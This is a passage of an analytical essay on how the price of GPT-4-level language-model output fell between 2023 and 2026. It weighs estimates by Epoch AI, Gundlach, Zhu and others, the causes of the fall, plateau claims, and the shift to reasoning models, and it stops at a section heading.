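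Erol and colleagues (2025) measured the average cost of a correct answer, which accounts for both price and reliability. If an attempt costs 1 cent and the model is right half the time, a correct answer costs 2 cents on average. Gundlach and colleagues report that Erol's team found this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but only by a factor of 3.23 per year on the harder 2024 AIME.

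The cost of a correct answer can also stay nearly flat while the cost of a given score drops. In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, the median full-credit answer cost 5.2 cents with models from before 2026 and 3.9 cents with models released since July 2026. On any one question the cost rose, because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell. But cheaper models can now answer many of the questions, so a customer who chooses the cheapest adequate model pays much less for the same score.

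Economists usually measure prices across a whole market instead of following the cheapest product. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, did this with 21,024 list prices and a capability score for each model, estimated from 64 benchmarks. The method, called a hedonic index, fits

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ,

with a separate δ for each month. The change in δ from one month to the next is the change in price for a model of constant capability.

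Zhu found that this price fell by about 40% (a factor of 1.7) per year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable ways of building the capability score give falls of 29% to 59% per year. The prices of individual models fell by just 7% per year, since companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that did more for a similar price.

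The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen.

This rate is much lower than Epoch AI's, partly because it averages over expensive models as well as cheap ones. But Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to Epoch AI's method. That price fell by a factor of only 1.6 per year (37%) for the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3 per year (57%) for a higher level, so the pace has very likely slowed since 2024.

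| Source | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | up to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| WeirdML | complete attempts at a given score | 2023 to 2025 | about 64 times |
| Emberson and Roodman, at Epoch AI | completed tasks at a given score | since 2023 | about 13 times |
| a16z | tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | up to November 2024 | about 10 times |
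| Gundlach and colleagues | whole benchmark runs | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Erol and colleagues | correct answers in mathematics | up to 2025 | 3.2 to 24.5 times |
| OECD | AI models of constant quality, including image and sound | March 2023 to January 2025 | about 2.4 times |
| Zhu | tokens at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 1.7 times |

The figures for the OECD and for Emberson and Roodman are as Zhu reports them. The rates for the cheapest model at a given score are the most relevant to someone who wanted GPT-4's capability and was free to switch models. The market-wide indexes better show how list prices changed in general.

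### Sam Altman's figure of 150

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, he said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

OpenAI's list prices don't support that. GPT-4o's blended price was 5 times lower than GPT-4's when GPT-4o launched, and 8.6 times lower after the August cut.

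Altman was probably thinking of GPT-4o mini, which was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input, 100 times for output and 143 times at the blended price. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, seems to have made the same mistake a year later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026), he gave GPT-4o's output price as 60 cents per million tokens, which is the price of GPT-4o mini.

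The mistake matters because GPT-4o was better than GPT-4 on most tests, while GPT-4o mini was worse on MMLU and much worse at recalling facts. *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* gives a fairer figure for OpenAI's main line of models. For a mix of 80% input and 20% output tokens, the price fell from $36 to $4 in 17 months. That is a fall of about 79% per year, or a factor of 4.7, which is about half of Altman's general rate. His rule of 10 times per year is still reasonable for the market as a whole, since it lies within the range other researchers have measured for the cheapest models.

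### What caused the fall

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in price among better algorithms, better hardware and stronger competition. They start with the prices of open-weight models, which any company can host. If one host charges far more than its costs, another can undercut it, so these prices should stay close to cost. Any fall in them should then come from better algorithms and hardware.

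They next divide by the improvement in hardware, on the assumption that the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 30% per year, which is a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. They attribute what is left to algorithms. For competition, they compare closed models with open ones. Their published rates allow a similar estimate, with all models in place of closed ones:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
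|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Better hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| All three, multiplied | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Algorithmic progress contributes the most on both tests, a factor of around 3 per year. The term here covers distillation, overtraining, mixtures of experts, better training text and more efficient serving software, so it includes nearly every technique in the earlier sections. The 90% intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME.

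The hardware figure may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a source titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", but a 30% gain in performance per dollar cuts costs by 23%, not 30%. With that correction, hardware contributes a factor of 1.3 and algorithms about 3.5.

These rates can't explain the whole fall in price from GPT-4 to Phi-4. Over 21 months, algorithmic progress of 3.2 times per year compounds to about 7.7 times, and hardware adds a factor of 1.9. Together they would make GPT-4-level output 14 times cheaper, but the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of about 310, which leaves a factor of about 22 unexplained.

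Part of the fall is probably due to GPT-4's launch price, which may have been far above cost. Algorithms may also have improved by more than a factor of 3 per year before Gundlach's data begin. Phi-4 matches GPT-4 on this test but not on everything, so some of the saving came from giving up abilities that the test doesn't measure.

### Fewer parameters or cheaper parameters

In an earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues split the improvement differently. A model can become cheaper because it needs fewer active parameters for the same quality, or because each active parameter costs less to serve. Distillation, overtraining and mixtures of experts reduce the number of active parameters. Smaller KV caches and better scheduling reduce the cost of serving each one.

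For the open models in the first table, the number of active parameters explains most of the differences in price:

| Model | Active parameters | Blended price | Price per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | $0.18 | 0.8 cents |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | $0.12 | 0.9 cents |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | $0.72 | 1.0 cents |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | $0.48 | 1.3 cents |

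GPT-4 doesn't fit this pattern. If it had 1.8 trillion parameters and used them all for every token, its price was 2.1 cents per billion parameters. Phi-4 would then be 129 times smaller and 2.4 times cheaper per parameter. But if GPT-4 was a mixture of experts that used only an eighth of its parameters for each token, its price was nearly 17 cents per billion active parameters. Phi-4 would then have 16 times fewer active parameters and be 19 times cheaper per active parameter. Without the true figures, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall in price came from smaller models.

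### How much competition contributed

Price cuts on a model that stayed the same are the most direct evidence of competition. In August 2024, Google cut Flash's blended price by a factor of 4 in a single day. The whole gap between GPT-4 and Flash is a factor of 286, or roughly four such cuts in a row (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256), so this one cut accounts for about a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

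Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the trend changed most on 1 May 2024, close to the launches of DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4o.

The timing is plausible, but the test can't separate competition from technology, because the new models that month were also technical improvements. DeepSeek-V2, for example, started a price war with a design that was cheaper to run. Du's p-value of 0.005 also looks too low, because it is correct only for a date chosen in advance. Du tried every date and picked the one that fit best, which makes a large break more likely to turn up by chance.

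Du's estimate for hardware is even more doubtful. Du attributes −0.9% of the fall in cost to better chips and slightly more than 100% to software and model design. The second figure is a residual, so it includes everything the calculation left unexplained, such as lower profit margins. Hardware's contribution was small but very probably not zero, because newer chips read memory more than twice as fast as those OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

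Epoch AI found no clear evidence that thinner margins explain the falling prices, though it didn't model the causes. a16z thought companies hosting open models had reduced margins across the industry. Both may be right about different parts of the market, since those companies have much less room to cut their margins than OpenAI had in 2023.

### Whether open-weight prices reveal cost

Gundlach's estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the assumption that the prices of open-weight models fall at the same rate as their costs. This holds if the markup stays constant, for example if hosts always charge twice their costs. But if the markup shrinks over time, some of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from competition.

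Some evidence supports the assumption. Erdil estimated that companies hosting Llama 3 charged only small markups, which leaves little room for margins to shrink. A market in which many hosts sell the same model is also among the most competitive in the AI industry.

The price of a model is not always a reliable guide to the cost of serving it. DeepSeek-V3's blended price rose from 18 to 48 cents in February 2025, when its launch discount ended, although the model had not changed. A researcher who treated those prices as costs would conclude that serving V3 had become 2.7 times less efficient overnight. Other companies could also host V3, so using the cheapest host's price would reduce this error, but few could serve such a large model as efficiently as DeepSeek.

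Prices for the same open model also vary a lot between hosts. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that the companies that create open models often charge much more than other hosts. Some hosts charge more for faster answers, which cost more to produce. Using the cheapest host's price reduces the effect of these differences. When a reader questioned this assumption, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts still set prices with speed in mind and said they were relying on theory because they knew of no measurements.

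The choice of models makes an even bigger difference. The estimate of 3 times per year covers only open models that improved on earlier ones in score or price. For all 72 open-model prices on GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of just 1.2 times per year, and the interval around that estimate includes a rise. After the adjustment for hardware, the typical open model became slightly less efficient on this test. This may be partly because developers also design models for speed, programming and other uses, and many newer models write longer answers.

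Their earlier post, which used different tests and a price per token, found that prices for open models fell by a factor of 3 to 4 per year with one method and about 12 with another. A factor of 3 per year is therefore a reasonable estimate of algorithmic progress for 2024 and 2025, but a true value of 2 or 6 would not be surprising.

### The price in 2026

In early 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens, according to Du. Its blended price in Epoch AI's data is $0.18, about 1/214 of GPT-4's. It easily beats the original GPT-4, scoring 88% on MMLU and 62% on GPQA Diamond, with a Chatbot Arena rating of 1358. Summarizing a million documents with it would cost about $400.

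The website Live in the Future lists OpenAI's GPT-5 nano at $0.40 per million output tokens, 1/150 of GPT-4's output price.

These prices are hardly lower than those of late 2024, when Phi-4 cost 12 cents and Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 13 cents. Gemini 2.0 Flash had cost 18 cents since February 2025. Buyers in 2026 got a better model for the money, but the price of GPT-4-level output had almost stopped falling.

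Newer small models are much more expensive. *RoTA-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from October, lists these prices:

| Model | Input | Output | Blended | Summarizing a million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 | $600 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, August 2024 | $0.075 | $0.30 | $0.13 | $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $2.25 | $5,000 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 2026 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.00 | $6,750 |

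Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models in that test, costs almost nine times as much as GPT-4o mini did. Gemini 3.6 Flash costs about 23 times as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash did after its price cut. These prices suggest that companies have lost interest in making GPT-4-level output even cheaper, but not that it has become more expensive, since both models are far more capable than GPT-4. In 2024, a16z had already described AI companies as willing to give up the low end of the market and concentrate on their best models.

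Customers who need GPT-4's knowledge of obscure facts usually still have to pay more than 18 cents. DeepSeek-V3, which matched GPT-4 on Li's test of such facts, had a regular price of 48 cents.

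## Whether a lower price for the same capability counts as progress

In 2024, as GPT-4-level output became far cheaper, some well-known critics argued that AI was reaching a plateau, because no company had released a model clearly better than GPT-4. An obvious reply is that offering the same capability at a hundredth of the price is also progress. Whether this reply works depends on what the critics claimed and on whether savings at GPT-4's level also help labs build better frontier models.

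### What the plateau claims said about price

In March 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *It’s been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations* that AI might be "reaching a plateau in terms of sheer capability". Google and Anthropic had spent a lot of money trying to beat GPT-4 decisively, but in his view had only matched it. He added that OpenAI had little protection from rivals who were catching up, and he expected "price wars".

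Marcus was right about the price wars, which began in China two months later and reached OpenAI and Google that summer. In November, he wrote in *CONFIRMED* that he expected language models to become a commodity, with price wars that would keep revenue low. At New Year, he listed the price war in *Review of past predictions* among the forecasts that had come true. He saw the fall in price as a symptom of the plateau, because companies that can't build a better model than their rivals have to compete on price.

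Competition explains only part of the fall. It can push a price down to cost, but no company could have sold GPT-4-level output for long at 1/300 of the original price unless that output had also become much cheaper to produce. In these posts, Marcus treated price wars as a threat to AI companies' profits and gave little attention to the techniques that made such prices possible.

*Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, December 2024) was more cautious, calling it premature to declare that larger models had stopped helping. It also suggested that lower prices could raise capability. Because the cost per token was falling fast, it would be "a big deal" if a model did much better after writing a million tokens on a task than after a hundred thousand. A footnote warned against taking further price falls for granted, because quantization and similar techniques were running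 into fundamental limits.

Willison called the fall in price his favorite trend of 2024. But he answered complaints that progress had slowed by pointing to models that handle images, sound and video, and didn't mention price. Summarizing the essay by Narayanan and his co-authors, Willison (2024) wrote of "the lack of a convincing leap forward in the two years since GPT-4". He seems to have thought prices could fall sharply without the best models getting much better.

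All of these writers knew that prices were falling, but they mostly didn't count this as an answer to the question they were asking.

### Quality-adjusted prices

Economists would count much of the fall in price as technical progress. A quality-adjusted price is the price of a product after allowing for changes in how good it is. Zhu's index of AI prices is one example. Statistical agencies make similar adjustments for computers, because a laptop that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast is a better buy.

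A fall in this price points to better technology if the seller's markup and the cost of its inputs haven't changed. If inputs have become cheaper too, their share of the fall has to be divided out, as in Gundlach's estimate for algorithms. Suppose that GPT-4-level output becomes 4 times cheaper in a year while chip rental falls by 30%, a factor of 1.43. At a constant markup, each token must take 4 / 1.43, or 2.8 times less chip time. Someone has found a better way to make the same product, which economists call technical progress even if the best product on the market doesn't improve.

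A lower price also changes what people can use a model for. A summary of a 1,500-word document had to be worth at least 9 cents to its user at GPT-4's launch price, but only 0.03 cents at Phi-4's. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel suspects that a good-enough model could be quite a lot smaller than today's frontier models. He suggests that shrinking such models may be more prudent than building bigger ones.

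Price isn't the only obstacle to wider use. Narayanan and colleagues agreed that people were getting far less out of existing models than they could, but blamed unreliable answers and slow product development. For example, making a food delivery app a hundred times cheaper to run doesn't make it more useful if it still works only 80% of the time.

### Effective compute

The other argument for counting efficiency as progress is that a lab can convert it into capability. Suppose a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality. A lab can train the same model for half the money, or keep its budget and train a model that would have taken twice the computation with the old method. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. Effective compute is the amount of computation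 the old method would have needed to get the same result, so the new method doubles the effective compute of any budget.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast effective compute grows through better methods. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each parameter and each training token becomes more useful every year:

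loss = A / (N × e^(n × t))^α + B / (D × e^(d × t))^β.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. The rates n and d measure how fast methods improve. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, effective compute grows at the rate n + d and doubles every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

The result was a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and Phi-4, that is a factor of about 6, with a range of 3 to 18. Even if chips hadn't become any cheaper, a lab that needed $60 million of computation to train a model in March 2023 could therefore have matched it for about $10 million in December 2024, or spent $60 million again on a model that would have cost about $360 million to train with the older methods.

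The estimate covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later training and the cost of running the model for users, so it doesn't directly measure the fall in the price of output. Its data also end in 2023, so applying it to the following 21 months assumes the trend continued.

The business professor Ethan Mollick cited this study in a blog post as showing "capabilities doubling every 5 to 14 months". In April 2024, Marcus replied in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that the study "says literally nothing about capabilities improving" and was only about the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

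Marcus was right that Mollick had misdescribed the result. Effective compute had been doubling, and twice the compute doesn't make a model twice as capable. But Marcus went too far, because the same formula implies that a lab with a fixed budget can train a better model each year. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, describes the result more accurately: performance improved as if computing power had doubled every 5 to 14 months, on top of the growth in actual computing power.

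### Cheaper copies and the best models

Marcus's claim was about the best models, and a cheaper model that matches GPT-4 doesn't make the best model better. He plotted MMLU scores for OpenAI's models and found large jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then only a small one to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. He acknowledged that scores near the top of a test have little room to rise, so he also looked at Connections, a New York Times puzzle on which models were still far from the maximum score, and saw the same pattern. He added that five to seven recent models were about as good as GPT-4 and none was clearly ahead.

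This was reasonable evidence that the best models on sale had improved little in 13 months, but weaker evidence that labs could no longer improve them. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but OpenAI sold it for much less than GPT-4, which would be odd for a model intended as a big step up. If OpenAI had used its efficiency gains to lower the price, that alone would explain why the scores stayed almost flat.

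A cheap model can also beat its single-attempt score if it answers a question several times and the software takes the most common answer. The tokens for 25 Phi-4 answers, each as long as one GPT-4 answer, cost a twelfth of what that GPT-4 answer would have cost. Microsoft used the same kind of voting to prepare Phi-4's training data. Voting helps less when a model keeps making the same mistake.

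A model can also keep trying until a checking program accepts its answer, but Narayanan and colleagues found that if the checker is slightly unreliable, performance on coding tasks often peaks after about 10 attempts and then falls. Cheap tokens can therefore improve results on some problems, but they don't turn a small model into a larger, better one.

### Distillation and margins

Distillation strengthens the objection, because a distilled model learns from a larger one and its low price partly reflects progress already made on that larger model. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If the best models stopped improving, distillation could keep lowering prices until the small models had learned most of what they could from the large ones. A price drop caused by distillation is therefore poor evidence that the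 best models will improve.

But distillation was only one of several causes. DeepSeek-V3 owed its low running cost mainly to its mixture-of-experts design and its small KV cache, neither of which requires a larger teacher. It also beat GPT-4o on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, so the savings didn't keep it at GPT-4's level. (DeepSeek did use some reasoning examples from another of its models, R1, in the later stages of V3's training.)

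Part of the fall in price came from thinner margins, which aren't technical progress. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for algorithms and hardware explain a factor of 14 of the 310-fold fall from GPT-4 to Phi-4, or a little under half on a logarithmic scale. So 310 is much too high as a measure of technical progress, though a factor of 14 in 21 months is still very fast compared with most technologies.

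### Gains that depend on scale or happen once

Past efficiency gains may also be a poor guide to future ones. Ho's team found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions were responsible. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small Transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested made the modern Transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before Transformers.

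They found much larger gains when they trained both types at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, reaching 29 times at the better of two levels of performance. They then extended the trend to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
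| From Kaplan's rule for model size to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times |
| All three, multiplied | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. With a budget of only 10^16 operations, the total gain would be about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. These figures are rough because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the team didn't test improvements in training data.

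If the estimates are roughly right, efficiency has depended on labs adopting Transformers and abandoning Kaplan's rule, two big changes they can't make again. The estimates also mean that a steady rate of progress can be an artifact of the comparison. If a lab trained the same mixture-of-experts design every year with a growing budget, its efficiency would seem to rise by about 63% per year compared with LSTMs but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

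This is a good reason not to extend Ho's rate far into the future, but it explains little of what happened after March 2023. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't have made later models cheaper than GPT-4. The switch to Hoffmann's rule could have made them cheaper if OpenAI had sized GPT-4 by the older rule, but only by a factor of about 4.

Scale dependence also partly favors the best models. A method whose advantage grows as models are trained with more computation helps the labs with the most computation more than anyone else, and tests on small models underestimate that advantage. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps small models. The study covers methods only through 2023, so it can't show which kind was more common among the methods that lowered prices in 2024.

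### Whether savings at GPT-4's level predict better frontier models

Whether a lower price for the same capability counts as progress depends partly on the definition of progress. Access to a given capability became much cheaper in 2023 and 2024, which is progress in one sense, but lower prices alone don't show whether frontier models improved. Narayanan and colleagues similarly called capability "a construct that's highly sensitive to how you measure it". They thought that reasonable people could disagree about whether progress had already slowed, even with the same evidence.

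Whether efficiency at a fixed level predicts gains at the top is a factual question, and the answer depends on the technique. A lab that wants a better frontier model needs to get more out of its training budget, and many ways of making output cheaper don't help with that:

| Technique | Makes output cheaper | Gets more from a training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Better training text | yes, because a smaller model will do | yes |
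| Mixture of experts | yes | yes |
| Distillation | yes | yes for the student, but only once a teacher exists |
| Smaller KV cache | yes | very little |
| Quantization after training | yes | no |
| Overtraining | yes | no, it uses more |
| Thinner margins | yes | no |

Overtraining is the clearest case. By the 20-to-1 rule, Meta could have spent Llama 3.3's training budget on a larger model that would probably have been slightly better. The smaller model made sense because many people would run it, but a lab trying to build the best model on a fixed budget would have chosen the larger one.

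Ho's rate means that training a model of a given quality takes about 2.8 times less computation each year. Under Hoffmann's rule, the best model size grows with the square root of the training budget, so the model would shrink by √2.8, or about 1.7 times. Gundlach estimates that better algorithms made serving about 3.2 times cheaper per year. Together, these figures suggest that a bit less than half of that saving, on a logarithmic scale, came from more efficient training, and the rest from methods that mainly help with serving. This is only a rough split, because Ho's and Gundlach's estimates cover different years.

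Even a real gain in training efficiency has less effect at the top. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this formula for the loss of a model trained by Hoffmann's rule with C operations:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

No model can reduce the loss below 1.7. A discovery that doubles effective compute cuts the loss above 1.7 by about 10%, whatever the budget. With 10^22 operations, that lowers the total loss from 2.116 to 2.074, an improvement of 0.042. With 10^25 operations, somewhat more than Llama 3.3's main training took, the total falls from 1.843 to 1.828, an improvement of 0.015. The same discovery therefore improves the larger model's loss by about a third as much.

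Cheaper serving helps people with small budgets even more. If the cost of running a model of a given size falls tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times as large. By Hoffmann's rule, training that larger model takes about 100 times as much computation. The benefit ends once the user can afford the best model available. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found in data from Artificial Analysis that the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the top scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

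This fits Marcus's account fairly well, because diminishing returns at the top would make models converge and let cheap ones catch up. But the gap may also have narrowed because the best models had few questions left to improve on. The formula also assumes that models only learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by trial and error or from text they generate themselves.

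A modest gain on a test of single questions could also correspond to a large gain in the long tasks a model can finish by itself. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task 35% of the time.

There is also some direct evidence that efficiency improved the best models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly scores rose from April 2024 to November 2025, with and without adjusting for the cost of running the test. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant cost rose about half as fast as scores overall, so roughly half of the progress was associated with spending more per run and the rest with better answers for the same money. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on competition mathematics and software problems.

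Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up since 2023, and models that write out their reasoning improved two to three times as fast as those that don't. These results rule out a simple version of the plateau claim, in which AI companies could only make existing capabilities cheaper. They don't prove that the same methods made GPT-4-level output cheap and improved the best models.

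## Whether the savings went into more capable models

A company that finds a cheaper way to produce tokens can lower its prices, keep the savings as profit or spend them on better models. The best models improved quickly after 2024, largely because companies trained them to reason at length, which uses many tokens. Cheaper tokens very probably helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Longer answers

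OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 that December. Before answering, o1 writes out a long chain of working, in which it can split a problem into steps, check a result and try another approach. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Willison quotes Karpathy's explanation that when models train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and code puzzles, they develop strategies that look like reasoning without anyone spelling them out.

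Writing out this reasoning multiplies the number of tokens a model produces. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

Suppose that the price per token falls tenfold while the tokens per answer rise twentyfold:

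| | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, old price | $60 | 500 | 3 cents |
| Long answer, old price | $60 | 10,000 | 60 cents |
| Long answer, new price | $6 | 10,000 | 6 cents |

At a tenth of the old price per token, an answer 20 times as long costs twice as much as the short one used to. Many customers will pay that for a better result, but far fewer would pay 20 times as much.

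Speed also matters, because a 10,000-token answer takes three minutes at GPT-4 Turbo's 55 tokens per second. At 150 tokens per second, the top speed Erdil gave for GPT-4o, it takes just over one. Erdil pointed out that keeping up with a human reader used to be fast enough, but a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees has to be faster. He thought this had led OpenAI to shrink its models more aggressively. So it is likely that cheap tokens made reasoning affordable and that plans for reasoning gave labs another reason to make tokens cheap.

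### Practice and training text

Cheap output can also improve the next model before any customer sees it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write out every attempt, so much of the training consists of inference. If a lab gives a model 100,000 problems and 64 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model writes 64 billion tokens. At GPT-4's launch price those would cost $3.8 million, and at DeepSeek-V3's regular price about $70,000. (A lab pays its own costs instead of list prices, and it also has to pay for updating the model, so these figures only give a sense of scale.)

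A lab can also train a new model on the output of an older one. DeepSeek did both. It built an early version of its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V2.5, a successor to V2, and used that version's output to help train V3. It then built the released R1 on V3. This is the clearest public case of a cheap model becoming the basis for a much more capable one. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 140 on Epoch AI's capability index, 7 points above V3 and 3 points below o1.

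### Epoch AI's capability index

No single test covers the whole period, because models soon get nearly everything right on the older ones, so Epoch AI's combined index is more useful here. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index that covers only mathematics:

probability that model i answers question j correctly = σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j)).

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the one LMSYS uses for Chatbot Arena ratings. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

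The scores below are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, in which GPT-4 scores 126, compared with 122 in an earlier edition of the index.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5, without reasoning | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 |
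| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record and another to the 10 record-setters without reasoning. The reasoning line rises 14 points per year, and the non-reasoning line rises 6 points. The reasoning line also starts almost 5 points higher in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. In mid-August 2026, Claude Fable 5 still held the record, 2 points below the reasoning line but within the range Epoch AI's fit allows.

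The two lines mostly cover different years. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the rate of 6 points describes progress up to February 2025. It doesn't show what models without reasoning would have achieved afterward.

The size of the speed-up also depends on how the index's scale is built. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as one from 85 to 100. Phi-4 scores 131 on the index, ahead of GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to believe given its weakness at recalling facts and following instructions. The date of the speed-up is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* placed its start in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If that's right, reasoning models can't have started it, but a date estimated from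 so few record-setting models could easily be off by some months.

The gains were also uneven. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reasoning barely helped on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photo was taken.

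### Better training or longer answers

Cheap tokens matter more for gains from longer answers than for gains from better training, because customers pay for the extra length every time they use the model.

In a study of reasoning models, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the training computation of OpenAI's models to their scores, then used it to estimate how much training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the actual total. Epoch AI attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to training and half to longer thinking. But 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers than its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, so some of the gain attributed to training also came from length.

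Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrected for this. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used and got nearly a straight line. From the line he read the score it would have had with only as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. He credited the gain up to that point to training and the rest to length:

| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
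|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME, practice version | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord's estimates are better than an even split, but they cover only one pair of models. He and Epoch AI also both had to assume that Anthropic built 3.7 Sonnet from 3.5 Sonnet. The two kinds of gain aren't fully separate, because 3.7 Sonnet couldn't have made good use of such long answers without its training.

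Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to a broader reading of such results. A model that finishes a day's programming will use more tokens than one that finishes an hour's, just as a person would need more hours. If the cost stays at the same fraction of what a person would charge, the extra spending isn't worrying. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but its charts use invented data. The objection doesn't affect Ord's figures much, because he compared both models on the same questions. It matters more for coding agents, whose tasks did get longer.

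### Frontier running costs and progress at a fixed budget

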